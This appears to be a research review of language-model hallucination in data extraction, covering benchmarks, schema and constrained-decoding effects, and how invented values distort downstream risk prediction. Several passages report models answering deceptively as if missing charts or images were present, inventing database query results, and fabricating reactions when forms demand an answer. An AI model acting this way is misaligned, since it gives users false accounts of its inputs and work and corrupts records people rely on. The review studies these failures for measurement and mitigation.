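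Newer models don't always abstain more. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and risks, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. That fits the evidence from smaller models that a network can contain a signal that it lacks the knowledge to answer, yet answer anyway.

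### Current rates with web search

Letting models look things up reduces hallucination a lot, though less than one might hope. HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims. A grading program then finds and reads the sources, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source is wrong or doesn't support it. In programming, a whole response counts as hallucinated if it contains even one invented package, import or function call.

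| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The average mixes claims with whole responses, so the separate rows are more informative. Search helped a lot in research and medicine, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal cases, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it in programming.

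Search mainly reduced faulty references. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% still had content that the source did not support. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although according to the paper the answers should not change over time.

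Some of these errors may be grading mistakes. The grader agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of judgments about content, compared with 92.5% agreement between two annotators. Many research papers are also available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open from the links they found. The models date from late 2025, so current ones probably do better.

GPT-5's hallucination rate averaged 71.8% on HalluHard, which is difficult by design. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models hallucinated only about 1% of their claims on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, even without search. A hallucination rate depends at least as much on the questions as on the model, so a company that wants to know its error rate has to measure it on its own material.

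In the 350 short questions, models were more likely to abstain when asked about artworks and papers that do not exist than about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to make a guess worthwhile. Claude's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers may be a similar case.

### Which rate matters for extraction

None of these rates applies directly when a model copies values from a document that the user supplies. AA-Omniscience is relevant only to columns that the model fills from memory. HalluHard's figures for unsupported content are closer because they measure whether a text supports a claim, but in HalluHard the model has to find the text itself. Fan and colleagues object that tests with a supplied document partly measure whether a model obeys the instruction to use nothing else. That objection doesn't matter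 to someone using the table, because a cell filled from memory against instructions is still unsupported.

Summarization tests come closer still, but many of them count the summaries that contain at least one unsupported statement. If each statement has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 18% of summaries with 20 statements will contain one. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test that likewise gives no credit to work with even one material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. A user who multiplies one of these per-document rates by the number of cells in a table will expect far too many errors.

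Errors in data extraction should be measured per cell, preferably with two rates. The share of filled cells that are wrong indicates how far to trust the values in the table. The share of cells the model fills, among those for which the document gives no value, shows whether it abstains when it should. A single error rate over all cells can hide a failure to abstain. If the documents state 95% of the values and the model copies those correctly but invents the other 5%, its overall error rate is only 5%, even though it never leaves a cell empty.

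## How false values enter extracted records

A record can contain a false value even when the model received the right document. The model may fill in a value that the schema requires but the document doesn't give, or it may copy a correct measurement from the wrong scan. How often this happens depends partly on the model and partly on choices people make before it reads anything, such as which fields may stay empty.

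### From document to record

*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects data on perovskite solar cells from research papers. A program extracts the text from each PDF and sends it to a language model with instructions and a schema. The model writes a record, and another program checks it against the schema. If the record doesn't fit, the program repeats the request with the error message attached, up to three times. Records that pass go into the database.

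Such records are usually written in JSON, a text format, for example {"age": 71, "enlarged_ventricles": "no"}. JSON Schema is the de facto standard for describing what a record may contain, according to *AI-assisted JSON Schema Creation and Mapping* (2025). Other formats work similarly. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used XML and a similar check to extract legal issues from 328,605 court judgments for about $1,150. That is about a third of a cent per judgment, so having people read the results would cost far more than producing them.

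The format check catches missing fields and values outside the permitted list, but it does not test whether the source document supports the value. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) calls this property faithfulness.

An empty field can mean that the article didn't report the value or that the model missed it, and the record looks the same either way. This happened with *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset about an industrial coating process, where the model extracting experiments from articles sometimes left out fields. Models also write "nothing found" in several ways. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026) counts an answer as empty if it is blank, "n/a", "none", a JSON record containing only such entries, or an error message from the pipeline. A program that recognizes only JSON's null as empty would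 store all of these as data.

### Constrained decoding

Software can also enforce the schema while the model writes, a technique called constrained decoding. At each step, the software finds the tokens that could continue a valid record, sets the probability of all others to zero and picks one of the allowed tokens. If the model finishes the record, it will fit the schema.

Suppose a hospital's schema requires "yes" or "no" under "enlarged ventricles", and a report contains nothing about the ventricles. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the software does the same arithmetic.

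| Start of the answer | Unconstrained | Only "yes" or "no" allowed | Null also allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The report does not mention..." | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| "no" | 6% | 60% | 50% |
| "yes" | 4% | 40% | 33% |
| null | 2% | 0% | 17% |

Without constraints, this model would nearly always say that the report lacks the answer. With them, it has to produce a "yes" or a "no", and the stored record doesn't show the 88% probability that was discarded. Allowing null makes abstention possible, but the constraints still discard the 88% rather than moving it to null, and the probabilities of the remaining options grow in proportion. The solar-cell pipeline always takes the most probable token, and with that setting the hospital's record would contain "no" whether or not null was allowed.

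In practice the prompt usually describes the schema too, which changes the probabilities, so only tests can show how much null helps.

### Required fields and the option to abstain

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, ran such a test on 13 models. The inputs included 40 social media posts with the number of likes and replies but no text from any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted, in prose, in JSON that allowed null or "insufficient evidence", or in JSON that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a typical quote. The table shows how often seven of the models invented a reaction.

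| Model | Prose | JSON, abstention allowed | JSON, answer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. This is convincing for GPT-5.5, because only the format changed. It is less so for the nine open models in the test, because eight of them also invented a reaction in at least 82% of the prose trials. One could also object that 12,400 likes are some evidence of a favorable reaction, though they don't support a quote.

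A second test avoids that objection. It used 20 customer support tickets for untranscribed phone calls, and GPT-5.5's fabrication rate again rose from 0% in prose to 100% with required fields. The model chose a customer sentiment from the closed list every time. In the free-text field for a quote, it always wrote a disclaimer such as "no quote available" instead of inventing one. A closed list allows a disclaimer only if the designer includes one as an option. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every field correctly.

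Allowing abstention solved the problem for GPT-5.5 but did little for the open models. All of them except Gemma 4 26B still invented a reaction in at least 92% of trials. Usman then tested five of the open models with constrained decoding and abstention allowed. All five invented a reaction every time, and none abstained on the sentiment, the themes or the quote in about 200 trials. Two of them did use "insufficient evidence" a total of 12 times in a less important field about how controversial the post was. So at least these two could produce the phrase, but it is unclear why they used it only there.

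Instructions did not reliably prevent invention either. In an earlier version of the prose task, telling models not to infer sentiment reduced invention from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5, although it completely stopped Phi-4 from inventing values. These results come from only ten trials per model.

Haiku's 0% has a drawback, because the model explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form, and a program treats that as a formatting error. A pipeline that repeats the request until the format is right could turn an honest refusal into an invented value. On the support tickets, Opus 4.8 instead returned a small JSON record of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. This also breaks the schema, but an engineer could easily write a program to recognize it.

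The tests used synthetic inputs in two subject areas, and the results in one didn't carry over to the other. Sonnet invented the crowd's reaction in 90% of trials but never invented a customer's words. It seems sensible to let the chosen model abstain on every field, then check whether it does so on documents known to lack the value.

### What benchmarks and examples teach

Some benchmarks, such as *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests extraction from images, tell models to fill a required field with a default if they can't find the value. The default for text is normally a hash sign, which is easy to spot, but for a closed list without a stated default it is the first permitted value, which looks like any other answer.

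Two newer benchmarks, both called ExtractBench, treat a value entered where the document has none as an error. The February *ExtractBench* (2026) counts it as a hallucination and counts a missing value as an omission. The July *ExtractBench* (2026) gives credit for a correct null and lowers the score for an invented value. That gives developers a reason to train models to leave a cell empty when the document has no value for it.

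Examples can also teach a model to state facts that its source doesn't contain. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on 100 summaries by doctors, some of which contained facts missing from the notes the model received. The model produced an average of 2.60 hallucinations per summary, which fell to 1.55 when the researchers trained it on the same summaries with the unsupported facts removed. GPT-4 averaged 0.70 with five of the original examples in its prompt, 0.40 after the researchers cleaned those examples, and 0.45 with no examples.

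They scored only 20 summaries per version, and the counts varied widely. The task also wasn't extraction. Still, anyone writing example records for a prompt should probably leave a cell empty wherever the example document doesn't state the value.

### Errors when the document has the answer

Invention may not be the main source of false values in a record. In *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction* (Rasromani, Kang and colleagues, 2025), models extracted 20 features of pancreatic cysts from CT and MRI reports, such as size, location and growth since an earlier scan. On 285 reports that people had labeled, GPT-4o got 97% of the values right when it reasoned step by step and 95% when it didn't. Two open models with 8 billion parameters improved from about 80% to 97–98% after training on GPT-4o's output. At 97% accuracy, about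 six of the 200 values extracted from ten reports would be wrong.

The researchers defined nine kinds of error. The examples below follow their definitions and are not all mistakes that a model made.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Value not in the report | The record gives a duct width of 4 mm, but the report doesn't mention the width |
| Missed value | The report gives a duct width of 6 mm, but the cell is empty |
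| Wrong lesion | The record describes a large harmless cyst instead of a smaller one with a thickened wall |
| Wrong date | The model calculates growth from a scan 12 months ago instead of the one 6 months ago |
| Miscalculation | A cyst grows from 20 to 25 mm, but the record gives 3 mm of growth |
| Misreading | The report rules out a nodule, but the record says "yes" |
| Lost uncertainty | "Likely" a nodule becomes a definite "yes" |
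| Invalid value | The record names a part of the pancreas that isn't on the permitted list |
| Conflict within the report | The findings give 25 mm and the conclusion 20 mm, and the model picks one |

A format check catches only invalid values and, if the field is required, missing ones. The most common mistakes were choosing or counting the wrong cysts and misunderstanding clinical language. Some mistakes were arithmetic. One model calculated 222 days between two scans that were 192 days apart, so the record gave an interval of seven months instead of six.

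Rasromani and colleagues observed no hallucinations. They had the models quote the report before giving each value, and at least 94.5% of the quotes matched it exactly, with only trivial changes in the others. But an accurate quote can still lead to a wrong value. GPT-4o correctly quoted "progressive septal enhancement" from a report but recorded thickened septations (walls inside the cyst), although the same report described them as thin.

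The absence of hallucinations also depends on the rules in the prompt. For most measurements, the models had to enter null if the report didn't mention the feature. For nine yes/no features, including nodules and a thickened wall, the default was "false". That is reasonable if radiologists always mention such findings when they see them. But it records absent and unmentioned findings the same way, as the "no/not mentioned" category did in the study of brain ventricles. A model that entered "false" without any evidence was following its instructions.

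Some rules conflicted. The researchers' definition of errors required null for a cyst that "may communicate with the duct", but the prompt told models to record "possibly ductal communication" as "yes". A mistake in the report can also cause a false value. One report read "There is enhancing mural nodules or solid components", probably because the word "no" was missing. The three radiologists in a comparison agreed on the patient's risk category, but both models chose a different one.

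### When the document is missing

In the extreme case, the model receives no document, perhaps because an upload failed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which researchers removed the charts from questions about them. The older model o3 responded deceptively, for example by answering as if it had the chart, 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI had removed inputs from some of GPT-5's training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

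Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 with reasoning failed 88.8% of the time when the prompt had strict output requirements and 54% when the requirements were lenient. GPT-5.1's rates were 34.3% and 34.1%. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 obeyed instead of abstaining. Strict instructions can't explain the whole increase, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 when the requirements were lenient. As in Usman's tests, the same restriction had a large effect on one model and almost none on another.

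Models from companies other than OpenAI have the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about images in 20 subject areas without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind that benchmarks often use, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

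If a hospital tests its pipeline on questions that contain clues to the answers, accuracy scores may not reveal that the images aren't reaching the model. On six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy without seeing any images, because the questions contained so many of these clues.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behavior to the training objective. Let Q be a question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them, and the difference is exactly

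I(A; V | Q)

If 98% of training images have the answer "no" to a question about a rare finding, the image can add at most 0.14 bits of information about the answer once the question is known, compared with 1 bit if half the answers are "yes". A model that always answers "no" is then nearly as good by this measure as one that uses the image. Ordinary training data also contains no blank or mismatched images, so it doesn't teach the model to abstain when it gets one.

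Ahmed and colleagues added blank images, unrelated images and wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, to the training data and marked abstention as the correct response. This and a first training stage that taught models to match images to questions reduced unsupported answers from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1% in 15 training runs on ten models. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind. The training also made one model, trained four times, wrongly abstain on 3.5–25.0% of valid images.

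The calculation should apply equally to a text document in place of the image, but the experiments covered only images.

### Which value gets invented

Ahmed and colleagues also offer an account of what a model fills in. Suppose it averages over the images that its training data makes likely for the question. The probability of an answer a to a question q is then

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) · p̂(v | q) dv

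where p̂(v | q) is how likely the training data makes image v for that question. If one kind of image is much more likely than the others, the model answers as if it had seen that kind. The averaging is an assumption, not something they proved, but it fits what Asadi and colleagues observed. They asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five types of missing medical image. "Normal" was among the most frequent single answers, but diseases were more common in total, and heart attacks and melanoma came up often.

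People tend to publish scans that show something abnormal, so what is typical in the training data may be unusual among patients. Invented findings may therefore lean towards disease even where most patients are healthy.

In 2023, McKenna and colleagues found that when models were asked whether one statement follows from another, they relied partly on whether a statement was familiar from training and on how common its words were. A model that does this could accept a familiar claim that the source text doesn't support. Knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rare one, would also bias extracted values toward familiar ones.

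A model can also infer a value from the rest of the document. In one of Usman's tickets, GPT-5.5 recorded the customer as "frustrated" when the call had high priority and the customer had contacted the company three times before. That is a sensible guess, but it makes the sentiment column partly a copy of the priority column.

Invented values are therefore systematic errors, which don't cancel out over a thousand rows as random noise would. Always taking the most probable token makes them even more uniform. In the ventricle example, a model that gives "no" a probability of 60% and "yes" 40% would enter "no" for every such report, and a risk model that uses the column would receive the same error repeatedly.

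### Queries and calls to other programs

A model that queries a database or calls another program also has to produce structured text, and it can invent the result as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers 500 prompts that required tools the model didn't have, such as database queries. According to a summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview invented nothing in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models had often written out both a query and its supposed result. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus 4.6, scored 61.8%, so a larger model isn't necessarily less likely to invent results.

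Models make similar errors when a tool exists but fails. When OpenAI made a web browsing tool return error messages, o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time, and GPT-5 with reasoning did so 11% of the time.

Knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, probably have the same weakness. If a schema requires a link type for every drug-disease pair in an article and doesn't include "no relation" as an option, the model has to assert a connection that may not be in the article.

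## What false values do to a predictive model that uses them as features

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 radiology reports through a language model to record which patients have enlarged ventricles, and 2% of the reports contain the finding. The model records it for 98% of those patients and invents it for 1% of the rest. It captures 196 of the 200 real cases, misses four and adds 98 false ones. The resulting data is 99% accurate, with 102 wrong entries out of 10,000, but a third of the 294 positives are false.

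The hospital uses this column as a feature in a model that predicts falls. Suppose 30% of patients with enlarged ventricles fall within a year, compared with 5% of the others.

| Entry in the table | Patients | True risk of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", correct | 196 | 30% |
| "Yes", invented | 98 | 5% |
| "No", correct | 9,702 | 5% |
| "No", finding missed | 4 | 30% |

Patients with a "yes" have an average risk of (196 × 30% + 98 × 5%) / 294, or about 21.7%. Those with a "no" have an average risk of about 5.0%, because four missed cases barely change the average among 9,706 patients. The predictive model therefore learns a difference of just under 17 percentage points instead of the real 25, a weakening that statisticians call attenuation.

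### How much the difference shrinks

The size of the effect depends on two shares. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of recorded positives that are true, here two thirds. The negative predictive value, NPV, is the share of recorded negatives that are true, here 99.96%. Each recorded group is a mixture of patients with and without the finding, and subtracting the average risk of one mixture from that of the other gives

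recorded difference = true difference × (PPV + NPV − 1)

In the example, the factor is about 0.67. If the entries were unrelated to the reports, PPV would equal the share of patients who have the finding and NPV would equal the share who don't, so the factor would be zero.

Accuracy is a poor guide to this factor, which also depends on how common the finding is and which type of error the model makes. If 20% of the reports contained the finding and the model made errors at the same rates, PPV would be 96% and the difference would shrink only to 23.9 points. A model that missed half of the 200 real cases and invented none would make 100 errors, about as many as before, but the recorded difference would be 24.7 points. For a rare finding, inventions weaken the association much more than omissions do. Omissions harm individual patients, since the 100 missed patients would get a score of about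 5% when their risk is 30%.

A similar rule covers measurements, such as the diameter of a cyst. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) gives the factor as

λ = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²)

where σ_error is the typical size of the errors and σ_true is the spread of the true values. If the errors are a third as large as the spread, the learned slope is about 10% too small, and if they are equally large, it is half what it should be. Perfect labels don't help, because the problem lies in the inputs.

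Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, found slopes close to half the true value in some simulations of machine-made features, and slopes well above it in others. They also reanalyzed a study of more than half a million speeches in the German parliament, which had found that speeches in language more typical of women got fewer reactions. The study's language scores came from a topic model, an older technique that groups words. After Canen and Enamorado corrected for measurement error, most of the effects grew by 50–100%. Their correction measures the same thing on separate parts of the data and keeps what the measurements have in common. It removes random variation in a model's output but not mistakes the model makes every time, because it assumes that the model is right on average.

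*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) used occupation scores from two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, as a feature in an equation that predicts wages. The disagreement between the models implied an attenuation factor of 0.88, meaning that errors in the scores shrink the coefficient to 88% of its true value. Correcting for those errors should therefore raise the coefficient by about 14%. Using each model's scores to correct the other's raised it by 25%, from 0.080 to 0.100, yet the paper describes this increase as exactly what the factor predicts. The calculation also assumes that the two models' errors are independent, which is doubtful for models from one company.

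### When errors depend on the outcome

The rule for the ventricles example assumes that, among patients with the same true finding, the language model is as likely to be wrong about those who will fall as about those who won't. This assumption can easily fail, for example if some reports mention unsteady walking and the model infers enlarged ventricles from it.

Suppose the model still invents 98 findings, but half of these patients later fall. The recorded groups then have risks of 36.7% and 4.6%, so the false entries exaggerate the difference in risk, making it 32 points instead of 25. They may also improve the predictions, because the column now contains information about walking. But the column's name is then misleading, and a doctor who took the result as evidence about ventricles would draw the wrong conclusion.

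Errors related to the outcome are worst when the information behind them won't be available in real use. A well-known example in finance is look-ahead bias. A language model that scores company news from 2015 may have learned in training what happened to the shares afterwards. That information may be accurate, so this isn't necessarily hallucination, but the statistical problem is the same because the feature partly contains the outcome.

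*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) measured the effect of look-ahead bias in simulated trading. Correcting for the bias reduced the apparent performance of Qwen2.5-14B in 2010–2020 by 45.4% for very large companies, 26.7% for medium-sized ones and 0.9% for small ones. This pattern is consistent with the model remembering most about the companies that its training corpus covers most. The correction did not reduce performance for 2025, which came after the model's training data ended. The reductions were smaller for Phi-4-14B.

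Many researchers in the field don't discuss the problem. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers for five kinds of bias, including look-ahead bias, and found that no single bias was discussed in more than 28% of the papers.

### When the error rate changes after training

As long as the error rate stays the same, the score of 21.7% is correct as the average risk of patients whose entry is "yes", and it already accounts for the false entries. The score can become wrong when someone trains the predictive model on data with one set of errors and uses it on data with another, because the model still gives every "yes" a score of 21.7%.

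| Change after training | Actual risk of patients with a "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| A new language model invents no findings | 30.0% |
| A new language model invents the finding in 5% of reports without it | 12.1% |
| At a new hospital, 20% of reports contain the finding | 29.0% |

Switching to a better language model therefore makes the risk scores too low until somebody refits the predictive model. The scores are too high if a hospital trains the predictive model on entries that people have checked and then runs it on unchecked ones. Patients whose average risk is 21.7% will then get a score of 30%.

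Changing the language model usually changes the errors. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found persistent disagreement even among leading models, and describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing an error profile. A hospital should probably store the language model's version with every value and retest the predictions after each update.

Retraining on newer data doesn't always fix the problem, because the predictions may have influenced that data. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated this for recommender systems, which suggest films or products. A language model may infer a missing user attribute, such as an occupation, and the system may then recommend items that suit it. The simulation added the recommended items to the user's history as if the user had chosen them, and the next version learned from that history. In the simulation, hallucinations introduced false signals, and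 recommendations became more polarized and self-reinforcing over time. By default, the simulated users accept every recommendation, which real users don't, although the design also allows real choices to be mixed in.

### When several features share an error

If a model describes the wrong cyst in a report, the size, location and wall thickness will all be wrong. They will also be consistent with each other, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Averaging three scores with independent errors would cut the variance of the error to a third, but averaging doesn't help when the scores all repeat the same error.

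Shared errors can also create an association between unrelated things. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) considers language models that score public submissions on AI policy for concern about safety and concern about explainability. Both scores depend on how the organization wrote its submission. If an alarmed tone raises both, they will rise and fall together even if the underlying concerns don't. Getting the same scores from a second run wouldn't reveal this.

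Errors in one feature also affect the weights of the others. Enlarged ventricles are more common in older people, so if the column recording them is unreliable, a predictive model can recover some of the lost information from age. This makes the predictions less inaccurate, but the weight on age then includes part of the ventricles' effect.

*ZeroDVFS* (2026) reports that a predictive model compensated for unreliable features in a system that allocates processor cores and speeds on small computers. Three language models extracted 13 features from each of 42 programs. All 126 answers were valid records with every field filled in, but the models often disagreed on some features. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave those features less weight and relied more on the others and on hardware measurements. Its predictions still explained more than 94% of the variation with 20–30% disagreement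 on the unreliable features. However, disagreement between the language models isn't the same as error, and XGBoost can't compensate if no reliable feature contains the missing information.

### Good predictions and bad decisions

The AUROC, the usual measure of a predictive model, can hide nearly all of this damage. A predictive model that uses only the ventricles column has an AUROC of 0.547 with the correct entries and 0.546 with the language model's, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Both scores are poor because one rare finding can't predict most falls, and the false entries would affect the score even less in a model with many other features. A third of the positives in a column may therefore be false even if a test of the whole system shows no loss of accuracy.

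The same errors can greatly change decisions. If the hospital sends a nurse to the home of everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, it will visit 294 patients, a third of whom have only the ordinary 5% risk. If it sets the limit at 25% instead, it will visit nobody, although 200 patients have an actual risk of 30%.

A model can therefore predict well overall while getting some decisions wrong and misrepresenting what a finding means. Testers should first decide which of these matters. An insurer that needs the expected number of falls may accept noisy features, while a doctor deciding about one patient needs that patient's entry to be right.

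### Tests with medical text

In *Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings*, Song, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether hallucinations affect predictions. Llama 3.1 8B summarized pathology reports from 7,982 patients with 32 types of cancer. Another model turned each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers representing the text, and a standard survival model used these numbers to rank the patients by risk. The survival model ordered pairs of patients correctly 75.2% of the time with the summaries and 69.4% with the original reports. The summaries improved the predictions despite their errors, perhaps because they left out irrelevant detail and corrected scanning mistakes.

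A medical student then compared 40 summaries with the reports and corrected 24 of them. The student made 36 corrections, including six to confused descriptions, five to errors about lymph nodes, three to wrong tumor stages and four to invented information. In one report, the patient's age had been removed for privacy, leaving the fragment "-year-old patient". The summary described a 1-year-old, although the patient was in their 40s. When Song and colleagues ran the corrected summaries through the same survival model, it divided the patients into the same high-risk and low-risk groups as before.

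This is encouraging but weak evidence that such errors are harmless. The test included only forty patients, and a score can change a lot without moving a patient from one half to the other. The researchers corrected only the summaries they tested and did not retrain the survival model. Cancer type alone put patients in the right order 73.7% of the time, so a summary that gets the type right already contains much of the information useful for prediction. A wrong lymph node count is also only a small part of a summary's embedding, but it would be the entire value in a column of lymph node counts. Song and colleagues ask other researchers to repeat the test on their own data.

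In *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025) tested a different kind of error on a much larger sample. They used notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for 35,774 patients, 11.8% of whom died. They corrupted 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the words and trained models to predict death. Performance held up fairly well when less than 10% of the words were corrupted, but fell significantly from 10% upwards. Models that counted words did better than those that used embeddings, and XGBoost with embeddings performed worse even at lower error rates.

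The damage consisted of misspellings and missing spaces, not false statements. A misspelled word usually becomes a rare string that the predictive model can't use, so information is lost. But if a note reads "no sepsis" and a language model records sepsis, the predictive model receives a usable word with the wrong meaning. The 10% threshold therefore shouldn't serve as a safe limit for hallucinations. The researchers also used a language model, Mixtral, to find spelling errors in real notes from Australian care homes, and it invented some, such as "angly" in a note that correctly read "angry".

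### Asking the language model for the risk

In some systems, the language model itself predicts the score from the features. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four language models to estimate the risk of hospitalization for 50 invented patients. Each profile had 15 relevant features, such as the current diagnosis. The researchers then added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye color, five at a time. They ran all 11 versions of each patient's profile through each model, with four wordings of the prompt and five repetitions, for a total of 44,000 runs.

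Adding the first five irrelevant features changed the scores most. The language models often gave such features weight. In some answers, being bilingual lowered the risk by 0.5, liking vegetables lowered it by 0.2, and having a driver's license raised it by 0.5. A model fitted to thousands of outcomes would probably learn to give liking vegetables almost no weight, but a language model asked for a score has no such data to work from.

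According to the paper's abstract, the effect was significant across all models and prompts, but the detailed results are weaker. The change in the scores grew significantly with the number of irrelevant features in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, and in only eight by the stricter threshold the researchers had set. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the growth was significant with one of the four prompts. The researchers measured the size of each change regardless of direction, so random differences between runs also count as instability. The added features were irrelevant, not false. Because the patients were invented and had no real outcomes, the audit measured the stability of the scores, not their accuracy.

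*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 language models with six ordinary machine-learning methods on seven predictions, using real outcomes from intensive care patients. The ordinary methods did better on nearly every measure. For death in hospital, the best AUROC was 0.909 for an ordinary method and 0.870 for a language model. For readmission within 30 days, the best ordinary method scored 0.733 and the best language model 0.523, which is barely better than guessing. The language models were more useful for choosing which features to include. They date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may predict better.

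### Letting the model define the features

*FeatEHR-LLM* (Karami, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to propose features. The language model receives a description of the prediction, the names and units of the variables and some summary statistics, but never a patient's record. It then writes short programs that calculate features, such as whether a patient had an episode of low blood pressure. Other software runs each program on every patient's record, and an ordinary predictive model learns how much weight to give each feature.

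The method was tested on eight predictions in four sets of intensive care data. Adding the features defined by the language model to simple statistics, such as each variable's mean and maximum, gave the best average result for seven of the eight. For sepsis, the AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.921. The advantage over tsfresh, a program that calculates many standard features without a language model, was often small, and tsfresh did better on one prediction. In a separate test on 1,000 patients, asking the language model directly for the risk of sepsis gave an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.927 for a predictive model that used only the language model's features.

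The language model can still invent a definition, such as a medically wrong limit for low blood pressure. But the program applies that limit to every patient in the same way, in training and in use, and if the resulting feature doesn't help to predict the outcome, the predictive model can give it little weight. A doctor can also find the mistake by reading a few lines of code, whereas finding 98 invented entries means reading the reports. Karami and colleagues nevertheless warn that a plausible but wrong definition could encode unsafe assumptions, and they recommend expert review of the features. A high AUROC can't replace this review, because a feature may predict well without measuring what it is named for.

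The prompt requires every program to return a number or a yes/no value, with a default such as 0 or "false" if there are no measurements. A patient whose blood pressure nobody measured may therefore look like one whose blood pressure never fell.

### Tests in other fields

Outside medicine, the closest test of false features comes from *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), in which a small model classified relations between terms in academic abstracts with the help of descriptions written by a language model. The researchers randomly replaced some of the descriptions to imitate hallucinations. The F1 score, which combines the share of relations the model finds with the share of its answers that are right, fell from 0.684 with the original descriptions to 0.683 with 5% replaced, 0.656 with 10% and 0.652 with 20%. The loss is modest, but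 random replacement is probably a mild test, because real hallucinations tend to err in the same direction.

Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, trained seven kinds of generator on health data to produce artificial patients. In the median artificial dataset, 99.1% of the records were "hallucinated", but for most generators the hallucination rate had no detectable effect on predictive models trained on the data. The largest estimated effect on the AUROC was a decrease of 0.0002.

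The generators weren't language models, and the researchers counted a record as hallucinated if no one in the real population had that exact combination of values. With dozens of columns, almost any new combination qualifies, even if each value is plausible and the relations between the columns are realistic. A predictive model learns from those relations, so it can learn from records of patients who don't exist. By contrast, an invented finding in a real patient's row breaks the link between the patient's condition and the outcome. Half of the hallucination rates were also between 98.5% and 100%, and such small variation makes an effect harder to detect.

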